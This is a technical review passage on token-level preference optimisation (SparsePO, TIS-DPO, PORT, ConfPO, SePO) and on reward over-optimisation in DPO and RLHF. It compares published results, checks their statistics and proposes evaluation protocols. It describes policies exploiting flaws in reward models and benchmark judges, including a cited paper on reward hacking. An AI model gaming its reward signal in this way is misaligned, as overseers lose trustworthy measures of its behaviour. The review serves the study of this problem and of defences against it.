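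$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SparsePO}} = -\log\sigma(u-\delta)$$

Here $u$ is DPO's margin with each token's log-ratio multiplied by a weight $m_u$. The second term, $\delta$, uses the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions. The divergence at each position is multiplied by a weight $m_d$ and summed over the response, and $\delta$ is $\beta$ times the difference between these sums, chosen minus rejected. The weights $m_u$ and $m_d$ can be the same or separate. The extra computation comes from the small network and from calculating the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at every position.

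Two features of this loss matter for over-optimisation. First, $\delta$ is a difference, so it does not limit total drift, and the policy can lower the loss by drifting further from the reference model on rejected responses. Second, the derivation assumes that the weights lie between 0 and 1 and are never exactly zero, but a ReLU has no upper limit and can output zero. Since the mask network learns from the same loss as the policy, it can lower the loss without improving the policy by giving more weight to tokens that already favour the chosen response.

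Christopoulou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. About 80% of the weights $m_u$ were zero at the start, and this share later fell to as little as 20%. The policies covered a much wider range of KL divergence than those from other methods, with little or no loss of reward. They present this as an advantage because it allows more varied text, but it is a reason for caution for a developer who wants to limit drift.

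Results on other tasks were mixed. After training on helpfulness and harmlessness data, Pythia 1.4B averaged 6.3 or 6.7 on reasoning and instruction tests with SparsePO, depending on the type of mask, and 5.7 with DPO. It had scored 7.2 before preference training. SparsePO with a shared mask solved more of the MBPP programming problems than DPO when allowed 100 attempts (64.8% against 62.4%), but slightly fewer with one. It did worse than DPO on HumanEval, another set of programming problems.

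### TIS-DPO: weight tokens by estimated reward

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, keep every token but multiply its log-ratio by a weight:

$$w_i = \exp\!\left(\mu\cdot\text{clamp}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi^-(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},\,-0.5,\,1.5\right)\right)$$

One model, $\pi^+$, favours good responses and the other, $\pi^-$, favours bad ones. The clamp limits their log-ratio to between −0.5 and 1.5, and $\mu$ is 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones. Weights therefore range from 0.6 to 4.5 in a chosen response and from 0.2 to 1.6 in a rejected one, so the method can amplify good tokens in chosen responses much more than bad tokens in rejected ones. In a summarisation run, the weighted reward of the chosen responses rose during training, whereas it fell under DPO.

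Liu and colleagues tried three ways of making the two models. The one that takes the least compute uses the starting model twice, prompted once as a harmless assistant and once as a harmful one. The other two train a pair of new models. One fine-tunes a model on the chosen responses and another on the rejected responses, and the other runs DPO once normally and once with the labels reversed. The table shows results for LLaMA2 7B on a safety dataset.

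| Method | Responses judged safe | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | |
| TIS-DPO, prompts | 75.9% | 49.4% |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned models | 89.6% | 66.7% |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained models | 96.7% | 79.3% |

The large gains required training two extra models the size of the policy, which takes more compute than training SePO's small scorer. The prompt version avoids this training but did no better than DPO. Liu and colleagues think this is because the dataset's responses differed from what the model would write. When the model generated the training pairs, 68.3% of responses were safe with the prompt version, compared with 49.8% with DPO. The prompt version may therefore be usable with on-policy pairs, though the evidence is a single comparison on safety prompts.

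Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object in *TokenRatio* that TIS-DPO still learns from one label per pair and only redistributes that signal among the tokens. They instead apply the Bradley-Terry model at every position, treating the chosen response's next token as preferred to the rejected response's. But the data still contains no labels for individual tokens. In the South African example, this model would assume a preference between the two full stops.

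Weights can also go out of date during training. *Se-DPO* recomputes them as the size of each token's implicit reward changes, and uses a small calibration network to adjust for how reliable that signal is. It reports gains over DPO of up to 9.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard. Its criticism of fixed weights also applies to SePO's stored selection. A frequency mask is fixed too, but it is not meant to track what the policy has learned.

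### PORT: reduce the effect of wrong labels

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses preference pairs with the wrong response labelled as chosen, rather than distribution shift. It is relevant here because its theory treats large gradients in the opposite way to ConfPO.

The theory compares the gradient from noisy labels with the gradient that correct labels would give. Let $\delta_t$ be the log-ratio of the $t$-th chosen token minus that of the $t$-th rejected token, and let $\eta$ be the probability that the label is wrong. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error in the gradient and show that the weights minimising it are

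$$w_t^* \propto \exp\big(-\lambda\,\eta\,\|\nabla\delta_t\|\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reweighting. Positions with large gradients get less weight, because a wrong label does the most damage there.

Nobody knows $\eta$ for a given pair, and computing every gradient would be expensive, so PORT uses a substitute. It ranks the probabilities of all tokens in a batch from 0 to 1 and compares the ranks of the two tokens at each position, $F_r$ for the rejected one and $F_c$ for the chosen one:

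$$w_t = \gamma\,\exp\big(-\rho\,(F_r - F_c)\big), \qquad \gamma = 1.5,\quad \rho = 0.3$$

PORT's main text includes the minus sign in the formula (Equation 10), but its overview diagram omits it. Suppose the rejected token ranks at 0.9 and the chosen one at 0.2, which PORT treats as evidence of a wrong label. The weight is 1.22 with the minus sign, below the neutral value of 1.5, but 1.85 without it, which would make training emphasise the suspicious position. The weight should be lower according to both the theorem and the diagram's caption, so Equation 10 is correct. Developers using the published code should still check which sign it has.

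The substitute is rough. Its correlation with the gradient measure was 0.45 over 8,752 tokens, so it accounts for only about 20% of that measure's variation. It also pairs tokens by position, so one extra word near the start of a response changes all the later pairings.

With these settings, every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02, so PORT gives even the most suspicious position more weight than DPO does. The factor $\gamma = 1.5$ has the same effect on the loss as raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.15. On validation data, the results depended much more on $\gamma$ than on $\rho$, so some of PORT's advantage may come from the larger effective $\beta$. Running DPO with $\beta = 0.15$ would test this.

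Zhu and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels for a set of instruction-following prompts. With LLaMA2 7B, the average gold reward was 3.82 for PORT and 2.66 for DPO. With Qwen3 4B, it was 2.98 for PORT and 2.18 for DPO. PORT beat SamS, the best of the methods that filter training examples, by only 0.14 on both models, which is within the variation between runs.

On harmlessness data with 40% of labels flipped, a classifier rated 53% of PORT's responses safe, compared with 38% of DPO's. This test used only 100 prompts, and a response can be safe without being useful. In an example from the paper, a user asks how to push a sister into a river, PORT's model replies with a rambling story about Mother's Day, and the classifier labels the reply harmless.

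### Do large gradients carry the preference or the error?

ConfPO treats a token with a large gradient as one the policy can learn a lot from, but in PORT's theory a wrong label does a lot of harm through such a token. Both can be true, because the gradient is the same size whether the label is right or wrong.

PORT's theory itself indicates when shrinking large gradients should help. If labels are wrong at random with probability $\epsilon$, its condition for an improvement is

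$$\epsilon > \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-m)\big]$$

where $m$ is DPO's margin on correctly labelled pairs. At the start of training $m$ is zero and the right-hand side is 0.5, so the condition fails for any error rate below 50%. Reweighting then removes more correct signal than error. If all margins were equal, the condition would hold once $m$ exceeded $\log((1-\epsilon)/\epsilon)$, which is 0.85 for 30% wrong labels and 2.2 for 10%.

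The same threshold follows from DPO's gradient. As the margin $m$ grows, the weight on a correctly labelled pair, $\sigma(-m)$, shrinks, while the weight on a similar pair with the wrong label, $\sigma(m)$, grows. Past the threshold, the total gradient from the wrongly labelled pairs outweighs that from the correctly labelled ones.

ConfPO's assumption is therefore more plausible early in training and with mostly correct labels, when a large gradient usually means the policy still has something to learn. PORT's assumption is more plausible late in training on data with many wrong labels, when the policy already separates most of the correctly labelled pairs. A developer could start with ConfPO's selection and reduce the weight of large gradients later, but neither paper tests this.

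In practice PORT contradicts ConfPO less than its theory does. The theory assumes that swapping the two responses leaves a weight unchanged, but in PORT's formula a swap reverses the difference in ranks. The formula therefore lowers some large gradients and raises others:

| Chosen token | Rejected token | PORT's theory | PORT's formula | ConfPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable | Improbable | Less weight | About 1.5 | Keeps both |
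| Improbable | Probable | Less weight | Down to 1.11 | Keeps the chosen token |
| Probable | Improbable | Less weight | Up to 2.02 | Keeps the rejected token |
| Probable | Probable | More weight | About 1.5 | Drops both |

The conflict is greatest in the second row. Suppose the policy gives a high probability to "Jacob" but the chosen response has "Cyril". If the label is right, PORT weakens the correction that would help the policy most. If the label is wrong, ConfPO concentrates training on a mistake.

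Distribution shift makes both rules less reliable. When another model wrote the responses, a token may be improbable only because the policy would have phrased the sentence differently. ConfPO may then select many tokens that reflect differences in style, and PORT may treat a good but unfamiliar answer as a labelling error.

The direction of a gradient may be more informative than its size. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives each rejected token a weight between 0 and 1, and lowers the weight when penalising the token is likely to interfere with preferred behaviour. In the South African pair, this rule might reduce the penalty on a word that the good answer also needs, even if the word is improbable, while still penalising "Jacob" at full strength.

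No direct comparison settles the question. Yoon and colleagues did not test ConfPO on deliberately flipped labels, and Zhu and colleagues did not include it among their baselines, though they cite estimates that 20% to 40% of labels in common preference datasets are wrong. If that holds for UltraFeedback, ConfPO achieved its gains despite considerable label noise, which weakens the case for shrinking large gradients by default.

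A developer can check their data by having a trusted judge relabel about 200 randomly chosen pairs. If the judge disagrees with few of the labels, PORT has little to correct. If it disagrees with many, the developer should fix or remove the doubtful pairs before selecting tokens, because ConfPO, the frequency mask and SePO all assume that each pair's label is correct.

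## Checking whether selection limited the damage

Most results in the last two sections are win rates at the end of training. A higher final win rate does not show that token selection limited over-optimisation, because selection might have made training more effective from the start. Yang and colleagues came closer to testing this in one experiment, where they trained a policy on preference data that seemed to make it worse.

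### Training on older, weaker data

Yang and colleagues used LLaMA2-Chat 13B as the policy and trained it on HH-RLHF, an early public dataset of preference pairs from Anthropic, which they chose because its responses are relatively poor. They compared SePO, set to train on 30% of tokens, with four methods that train on every token.

| Training on HH-RLHF | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
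|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.4% | 7.7% | 12.0% |
| SePO | 8.81% | 8.4% | 13.63% |
| RRHF | 7.82% | 7.4% | 11.7% |
| SimPO | 7.5% | 7.35% | 11.39% |
| DPO | 7.42% | 7.18% | 10.63% |
| IPO | 6.5% | 5.98% | 9.5% |

SePO raised every score and the four other methods lowered them all, but the changes are small for benchmarks of this size. A win rate of 12% on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.88/500}$, or 1.5 percentage points. For a win rate of 8.4% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the standard error is 1.0 points. The standard errors for the difference between two models are about 2.1 points on Arena-Hard and 1.4 on AlpacaEval. SePO's gains over the starting model (1.6 and 0.4 points) and DPO's losses (1.4 and 1.0 points) are all smaller than the standard error for the same benchmark.

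This calculation probably overstates the error on Arena-Hard, where the judge compares each pair of responses in both orders. Yoon and colleagues report confidence intervals for several other models with Arena-Hard win rates between 10% and 13%, which imply standard errors of 0.6 to 0.8 points. With errors of that size, SePO's 3-point lead over DPO is unlikely to be chance. It remains uncertain whether DPO really harmed the policy or SePO really improved it.

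The agreement among the four methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because every comparison uses the same measurement of the starting model. If that measurement was a point too high by chance, all four methods would look more harmful than they were.

Better data made a much larger difference than selection. With the same policy, SePO on HH-RLHF scored almost 5 points lower in length-controlled win rate than ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. At best, selection kept the weak data from harming the policy, but the policy still learned little from it.

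### Why the other methods may have done worse

The experiment covers one policy and one dataset, and its results come from finished models. It does not vary the optimisation pressure, so it cannot show whether more training first helped and then hurt, which is the pattern that defines over-optimisation.

The policy may instead have learned to imitate responses worse than its own. This is plausible because Pan and colleagues found that the chosen responses largely determine the quality of a DPO policy. The timing of the decline would help distinguish the two explanations. The win rate would probably rise before it fell if the policy was exploiting errors in the preference signal, but would probably fall from the start if it was imitating weaker responses.

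The final scores don't fit either explanation well. RRHF includes a term that directly trains the policy to imitate the chosen responses, yet it did the least damage of the four methods. IPO did the most damage, although its loss penalises very wide margins, which should discourage the policy from exploiting the signal without limit. These differences are close to the sampling error. A more direct test would be to fine-tune the policy on the chosen responses with no preference loss. If its win rate fell as much as it did with DPO, imitation would be enough to explain the decline.

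SePO may also have changed the policy less than the other methods. A policy that changes little cannot get much worse, and SePO's scores were close to the starting model's. Selecting fewer tokens does not by itself weaken training, because SePO's loss gives each selected token a larger gradient. But the learning rate and the scale $\beta$ also affect how much a policy changes, and Yang and colleagues do not report the KL divergence of the trained models. Stopping DPO early might have protected the policy just as well.

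SePO's loss also differs from DPO's in having no reference policy and from SimPO's in having no margin term. To isolate the effect of selection, a developer would have to run SePO's loss with a selection share of 100%.

### Which data trained the scorer model

Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that they train the scorer model on the out-of-distribution data itself, here HH-RLHF. In describing the experiment, they mention only a scorer based on TinyLLaMA. They also used a TinyLLaMA scorer in the main experiments, trained on UltraFeedback. The *SePO2024* page on Hugging Face, which holds the released models, lists one TinyLLaMA scorer and does not name its training data.

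The scorer was probably trained on HH-RLHF, since the introduction is the clearest evidence. If it was trained on UltraFeedback instead, SePO indirectly used 61,135 better preference pairs that the other methods never used, which made the comparison unfair.

A scorer trained on the same weak data can still filter out some random errors. Suppose 30% of the pairs about the South African president have the wrong answer labelled as chosen. The scorer learns from the majority, so it gives "Cyril" a high score and "Jacob" a low one. In a mislabelled pair, "Jacob" appears in the chosen response, where SePO selects only the highest-scoring tokens, and "Cyril" appears in the rejected response, where it selects only the lowest-scoring ones. Both names therefore stay out of the loss. The wrong label still affects the tokens that SePO selects instead, but these probably matter less.

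Now suppose that most labels favour the outdated answer. The scorer gives "Jacob" a high score, and SePO concentrates training on that token. Selection can remove weak or inconsistent signals, but it cannot correct a consistent error in the labels and may amplify it. This limits its value against over-optimisation, because a policy gains most from consistent errors in the signal.

Correcting consistent errors requires better labels. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable demonstrations and comparisons, partly with small language models, in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. They favour refining the labels over preference optimisation when supervision is unreliable.

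### ConfPO's win rates against KL divergence

Yoon and colleagues tested over-optimisation more directly. They trained Mistral 7B base and Llama 3 8B base with SimPO and ConfPO under various hyperparameters, then plotted each model's win rate against its KL divergence. ConfPO's curve lay above SimPO's for both base models. They conclude that ConfPO reduces over-optimisation by making better use of a given amount of divergence.

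A higher curve is useful, but it does not necessarily mean that over-optimisation starts later. In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, the position of the peak depends only on the ratio of $a$ (the early gain) to $b$ (the erosion by the proxy's errors). Raising both coefficients by 10% lifts the whole curve and makes the decline after the peak 10% steeper, but the peak stays at the same divergence. Lowering $b$ alone moves the peak to a higher divergence, so a developer can train further before the policy gets worse.

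Each point on the curves is also a separate model with its own settings, so both the settings and the divergence vary between points. If the two methods' points cover different settings, one method can look better only because its settings were better. In the main comparison between the methods, Yoon and colleagues tuned ConfPO over three values of $\beta$ and six of the margin $\gamma$, but ran SimPO with its published settings. ConfPO generally worked best with a lower $\beta$ and a higher $\gamma$ than SimPO.

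ConfPO's explanation is that leaving out unimportant tokens prevents pointless changes to the policy. The tokens it leaves out are predictable, and small changes to them each add little divergence. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.97 adds about 0.013 nats at that position, if all other tokens count as a single alternative, while raising one from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.087 nats. But 200 of the smaller changes would add 2.6 nats, so leaving these tokens out could noticeably reduce divergence in a long response.

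To check whether ConfPO reduces KL divergence in the way Yoon and colleagues suggest, a developer can compute the divergence at every position of newly sampled responses and sum it separately for predictable and unpredictable tokens. If they are right, most of the reduction should come from the predictable tokens. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on over-optimisation needs further study.

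### Two random-mask controls that seem to disagree

Yoon and colleagues ran a random-mask control for ConfPO, training on equally many randomly chosen tokens, with the following length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model | SimPO, all tokens | Random tokens | ConfPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base | 27.1% | 23.3% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 27.0% | 24.0% | 28.3% |

ConfPO's win rates were 5.6 and 4.3 points higher than those of random token selection. The difference between two of these win rates has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the leads are about 2.5 and 2 standard errors. This is the best direct evidence that the choice of tokens matters. ConfPO's leads over training on all tokens are only 1.8 and 1.3 points.

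It is less clear why random selection did worse than using every token. On average, a random sample of tokens gives nearly the same score as the full response, with some added noise. If a response has 300 tokens, the mask keeps 120, and the tokens' log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 1, the average over the kept tokens typically differs from the full average by about 0.07. With $\beta = 1.5$, this adds noise of about 0.15 to the difference between the two responses' scores, which is small compared with the margin of 1.6 that ConfPO used for Mistral. The gradients are also noisier, but a loss of 3 or 4 points still seems large.

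Some of that loss may be chance, and some may come from unsuitable settings. Yoon and colleagues tuned the settings they list for ConfPO. With $\beta = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 1.6$, training aims for a gap of about 1.1 between the average log-probabilities of the two responses. That gap is moderate for improbable tokens, whose log-probabilities are already well below zero. Random tokens are mostly predictable, so the same gap requires a much larger change to the policy. If the random control used ConfPO's settings, training may have changed its policy too much, in which case ConfPO's lead over it would overstate the benefit of choosing the right tokens.

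Saini and colleagues seem to have found that random masking is harmless. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 50.43% without masking and 50.18% with 50 random token types masked. Masking the 50 or so most common types raised the win rate to 53.06%.

However, the two masks removed very different amounts of text. In a separate count with the Qwen2.5 tokeniser, the 52 most common types made up 37.6% of all tokens. Saini and colleagues needed about 20,900 random types to cover the same share. At that rate, 50 random types would cover about 0.09% of tokens. Their control was therefore almost the same as ordinary DPO, and its result does not conflict with ConfPO's.

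A fair control for the frequency mask would leave out about 36% of the tokens at random, since the mask covers about that share of Llama 3's tokens. Saini and colleagues matched the number of tokens when they deleted text and scored the rest with a reward model, but they did not train a policy with this kind of control.

The control is still useful as a near-repeat of DPO. Masking 50 low-frequency types, which gave 49.55%, should also have removed very little text. The results of these three nearly identical treatments differ by 0.9 points, which gives a rough idea of the variation between runs. The frequency mask's lead of 2.6 points over DPO is clearly larger.

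Yang and colleagues do not report a random-mask control for SePO, so the same question remains open there.

Random baselines are also worth running when a method selects whole preference pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared an active-selection method for DPO with random selection over several seeds and found random selection hard to beat.

### A comparison on the policies' own responses

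Saini and colleagues also compared several token-level methods under the same conditions, training each policy on pairs of its own responses. The comparison includes TGDPO and TDPO, which both keep every token. TGDPO uses token-level rewards to guide DPO, and TDPO controls the KL divergence at each token.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard |
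|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.7% | 52.1% | 50.4% | 34.9% |
| SimPO | 47.8% | 51.6% | 48.5% | 32.8% |
| SePO | 50.6% | 52.3% | 50.7% | 35.1% |
| SparsePO | 51.1% | 52.6% | 51.4% | 35.4% |
| TDPO | 49.9% | 53.0% | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| TGDPO | 51.4% | 52.8% | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Frequency mask | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.1% | 36.5% |

SePO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was higher than DPO's by 0.9 points with Qwen and 0.3 points with Llama. Saini and colleagues give an uncertainty of about 0.7 points for each win rate, so neither lead is convincing. The true uncertainty may be larger, since a win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a simple sampling error of 1.8 points. On Arena-Hard, SePO led DPO by 0.2 points with both models.

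SePO beat SimPO by more than 2 points on AlpacaEval 2 with both models. This could be a benefit of selection, since SimPO's loss is the closest to SePO's. However, SimPO used twice SePO's learning rate in this comparison and did worse than DPO, whereas in Yoon and colleagues' experiments it beat DPO by 5 points on the same Llama model. A selection method built on SimPO can therefore beat SimPO without beating DPO, so a comparison should include both baselines.

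Saini and colleagues had proposed the winning method themselves, which is a reason to want an independent repeat. They left ConfPO out of their comparison. For the SePO run, they report the selection share and learning rate but not the scorer model, and a weak scorer could have worsened SePO's results.

SePO's advantage over DPO was larger in its original tests on UltraFeedback, at 1.4 to 6.6 points of length-controlled win rate. Selection may help more when other models wrote the responses, as they did in UltraFeedback. But different researchers ran the newer comparison, and they also used stronger policies and different settings, so it cannot show which change mattered.

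*Se-DPO* also reports a modest gain for on-policy pairs. Its baseline with fixed token weights, which gives some tokens more influence but drops none, beat DPO by 0.4 to 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 in four settings.

The results for its main method, in which the weights change during training, show why one or two benchmarks are not enough. With one set of labels for Llama 3 8B, Se-DPO had a raw win rate of 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.8% for DPO, and a win rate of 43.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 36.2%. But its MT-Bench score was 6.9, compared with 8.2 for DPO and 7.9 before preference training. With labels from another reward model, the MT-Bench score was 7.4 for Se-DPO and 8.0 for DPO.

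This could mean the policy became better at satisfying the judges of the first two benchmarks without improving overall. Longer responses may also have contributed to the AlpacaEval 2 figures, which have no length correction. MT-Bench scores did not clearly drop for two smaller models. *Se-DPO* trained these with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, so smaller changes to the policy may have prevented a drop.

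### A test that could settle the question

Developers need to compare whole training runs to tell whether selection limits over-optimisation. The following protocol addresses the main weaknesses of the published tests.

1. **Train three versions with one loss.** The first uses all tokens, the second uses the selected tokens, and the third uses a random mask. Give each the same data and the same number of tuning runs, and use at least three random seeds. Include ordinary DPO as well if it is the method that selection would replace.

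2. **Match the random mask to the selection.** Keep the same number of tokens in each response. For SePO, draw the mask once and store it. For ConfPO, draw a new mask at every step, because ConfPO also updates its selection at every step. For a frequency mask, match the number of tokens it removes and not the number of token types.

3. **Train past the peak and compare at equal KL divergence.** Save checkpoints throughout each run, including some after the win rate has begun to fall. Estimate the divergence on new responses, over all their tokens and not just the selected ones.

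4. **Compare with early-stopped full training.** Choose the best checkpoint of every version on one set of prompts, then compare these checkpoints on another set. If selection's best checkpoint is no better than the best one from full training, stopping early gives the same benefit with less work.

5. **Hold back a gold reward.** Use human judgements or a gold model that had no part in labelling the pairs, training the scorer model or choosing the settings. Track the training loss on held-out pairs as well. A falling loss with a falling gold reward suggests over-optimisation.

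6. **Test on shifted prompts.** Use one set that resembles the training prompts and at least one from the intended use, with harder examples. Report the results separately, since an average can hide a decline on the unfamiliar prompts. Add tasks that selection might damage, such as mathematics, coding and conversations with several turns.

The invented results below show why the third step matters.

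| Updates | KL, all tokens | Win rate, all tokens | KL, selected tokens | Win rate, selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 14% | 3 | 12% |
| 200 | 20 | 12% | 8 | 14% |
| 400 | 45 | 8% | 20 | 12% |

Selection only slowed the training down. After 400 updates, the win rate is 12% with selection and 8% without it, but both versions have a win rate of 14% at 8 nats and 12% at 20 nats. A developer could get the same result by training on all tokens for half as long.

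Comparing the trained models directly also takes far fewer judgements than comparing each with a much stronger baseline. If two models have win rates of 12% and 14% against the baseline, a test needs about 4,400 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one model wins 55% of direct comparisons with the other, about 800 prompts are enough. The direct comparison should present each pair of responses in both orders and control for length.

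To find the cause of a decline, a developer needs some control over the data. The developer can have a gold model label two sets of response pairs, one written by a weaker model and one by the policy itself. A second copy of each set can then be given deliberately biased labels, such as ones that favour longer responses. If training on all tokens of the weaker model's responses makes the policy worse even when the labels are correct, exploitation of wrong labels cannot be the cause. If selecting tokens helps with that correctly labelled set but not with the biased labels, it protects the policy from poor responses but not from a flawed preference signal.

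## Choosing between token selection and other limits

Token selection changes which parts of a response the policy learns from. It cannot correct a wrong label, supply comparisons that the data lacks, or limit how far the policy drifts. Other methods address those problems but require very different amounts of resources, so developers should choose which method to try first based on the cause of the decline.

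### A stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop

A KL penalty and early stopping both limit how far training can exploit errors in the preference signal, but neither corrects them. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the two had nearly the same effect.

Relying on the penalty alone can limit how much the policy improves. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the preference labels and trained a policy with PPO against a single reward model. They needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and this weight considerably reduced the final gold reward. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) explain that the penalty does not address the reward model's errors, and that developers want the policy to move away from the reference policy when the improvement is real.

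In DPO, the coefficient $\beta$ gives even less control. The loss pushes the policy along

$$\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_c\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big)$$

where $u$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio margin. As Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, point out, $\beta$ changes the size of this step for each pair but not its direction. If the step moves probability from both responses to an unlabelled one, a higher $\beta$ only limits how far that goes.

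Early stopping needs no change to the training method, but it depends on choosing the checkpoint by the right measure. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback for several epochs. With DPO, the win rate against the starting model rose at first and then fell considerably. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one, so a developer should choose by trusted win rate. This requires a few hundred judgements per checkpoint, but still takes fewer resources than most of the alternatives.

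### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a policy will find it harder to exploit them all at once. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. These invented scores show the difference:

| Response | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
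|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Odd | 4.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

The mean selects the odd response because one model scores it far too high, while the other two rules select the ordinary one. If all five models had given the odd response a score of 4, all three rules would have selected it.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models of 44 million parameters on the same data with different random seeds. With 25% of labels wrong and up to 12,500 draws in best-of-N sampling, averaging the models' scores still led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. The final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with single reward models. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single model needed a penalty 20 times as large.

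Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles. They trained 25 reward models on human preference data for each task and model size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time, in both summarisation and dialogue. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but some errors remained because every member made them. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and those trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short.

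Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors matter. If $J$ reward models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$ between them, the ensemble is worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With $\rho = 0.5$, five models are worth 1.7 and no number of models is worth more than 2. Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the ensemble overrates the best of $K$ responses. For Gaussian errors, the part of the bound that depends on the search is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log K/J_{\text{eff}}}$, so five such models lower it by only 23%.

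Afrin and Shihab also prove that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error that all its members share, because disagreement measures only the errors on which members differ. Finding shared errors therefore requires trusted labels from outside the ensemble. If the judge that supplies these labels is sometimes wrong, its mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble, so Afrin and Shihab recommend two independent checks of different kinds, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge.

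The minimum and variance of the ensemble members' scores are meaningful only if those scores share a zero point, which the usual training loss does not set. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small loss term that pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero.

The main drawback of an ensemble is the computation needed to run every member on every response. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), developers can reduce this computation by training several output layers or small adapters on one shared network, or by averaging the weights of several reward models into one. Members that share a network have even more of their training in common, so they may also share more errors. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that produces a distribution of rewards instead of a single score, and uses that distribution to derive the reward for training. The reward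 model then estimates the uncertainty itself, but the method still depends on that estimate being accurate.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses

Pessimism means giving a response a lower score when its reward is uncertain. Ensembles with a cautious rule are one form of it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, propose a cheaper form for best-of-N sampling that needs only one reward model:

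1. Sample ordinary responses from the policy.
2. Train a small network $P$ to predict the reward model's hidden state $T$ for each of them.
3. Draw N responses to a new prompt and choose the one with the highest value of

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2$$

The prediction error should be small for responses like those in the first step and larger for unusual ones. Scoring a response takes two extra forward passes, which can run in parallel with the reward model.

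Yu and colleagues tested this on responses from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, with N up to 512. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, but also used it on the harder MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, which is mostly not mathematics. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
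| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty, so a developer who saw this result should replace the reward model rather than tune $\lambda$.

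Part of the gain may come from answer format. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the response that the reward model scored highest was wrong and also ignored the required format, and they think the format explains its high penalty. Familiarity is useful when typical responses are usually good, but the penalty would also lower the score of a correct answer in an unusual style. So far, the method has only been used as a filter for best-of-N. A policy trained against the penalised score could learn to produce bad responses that the predictor scores as familiar.

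Accuracy depends on what the predictor is trained to predict and on its size. Predicting a random network's output instead of the reward model's hidden state reduced the best accuracy at N = 512 from 81.0% to 74.9%. Larger predictors matched the hidden states more closely but gave slightly lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted the unusual responses well.

### Fresh labels on the policy's own responses

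New labels are the only remedy here that adds information about what people want. They can cover responses that the old data lacks, and they can correct errors that every reward model in an ensemble shares if the new judge does not make the same errors.

Wolf and colleagues' experiments with iterated RLHF support relabelling, but in every round the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards moved apart again at high KL divergence. A new reward model can therefore also be over-optimised, and the developer still has to decide when to stop.

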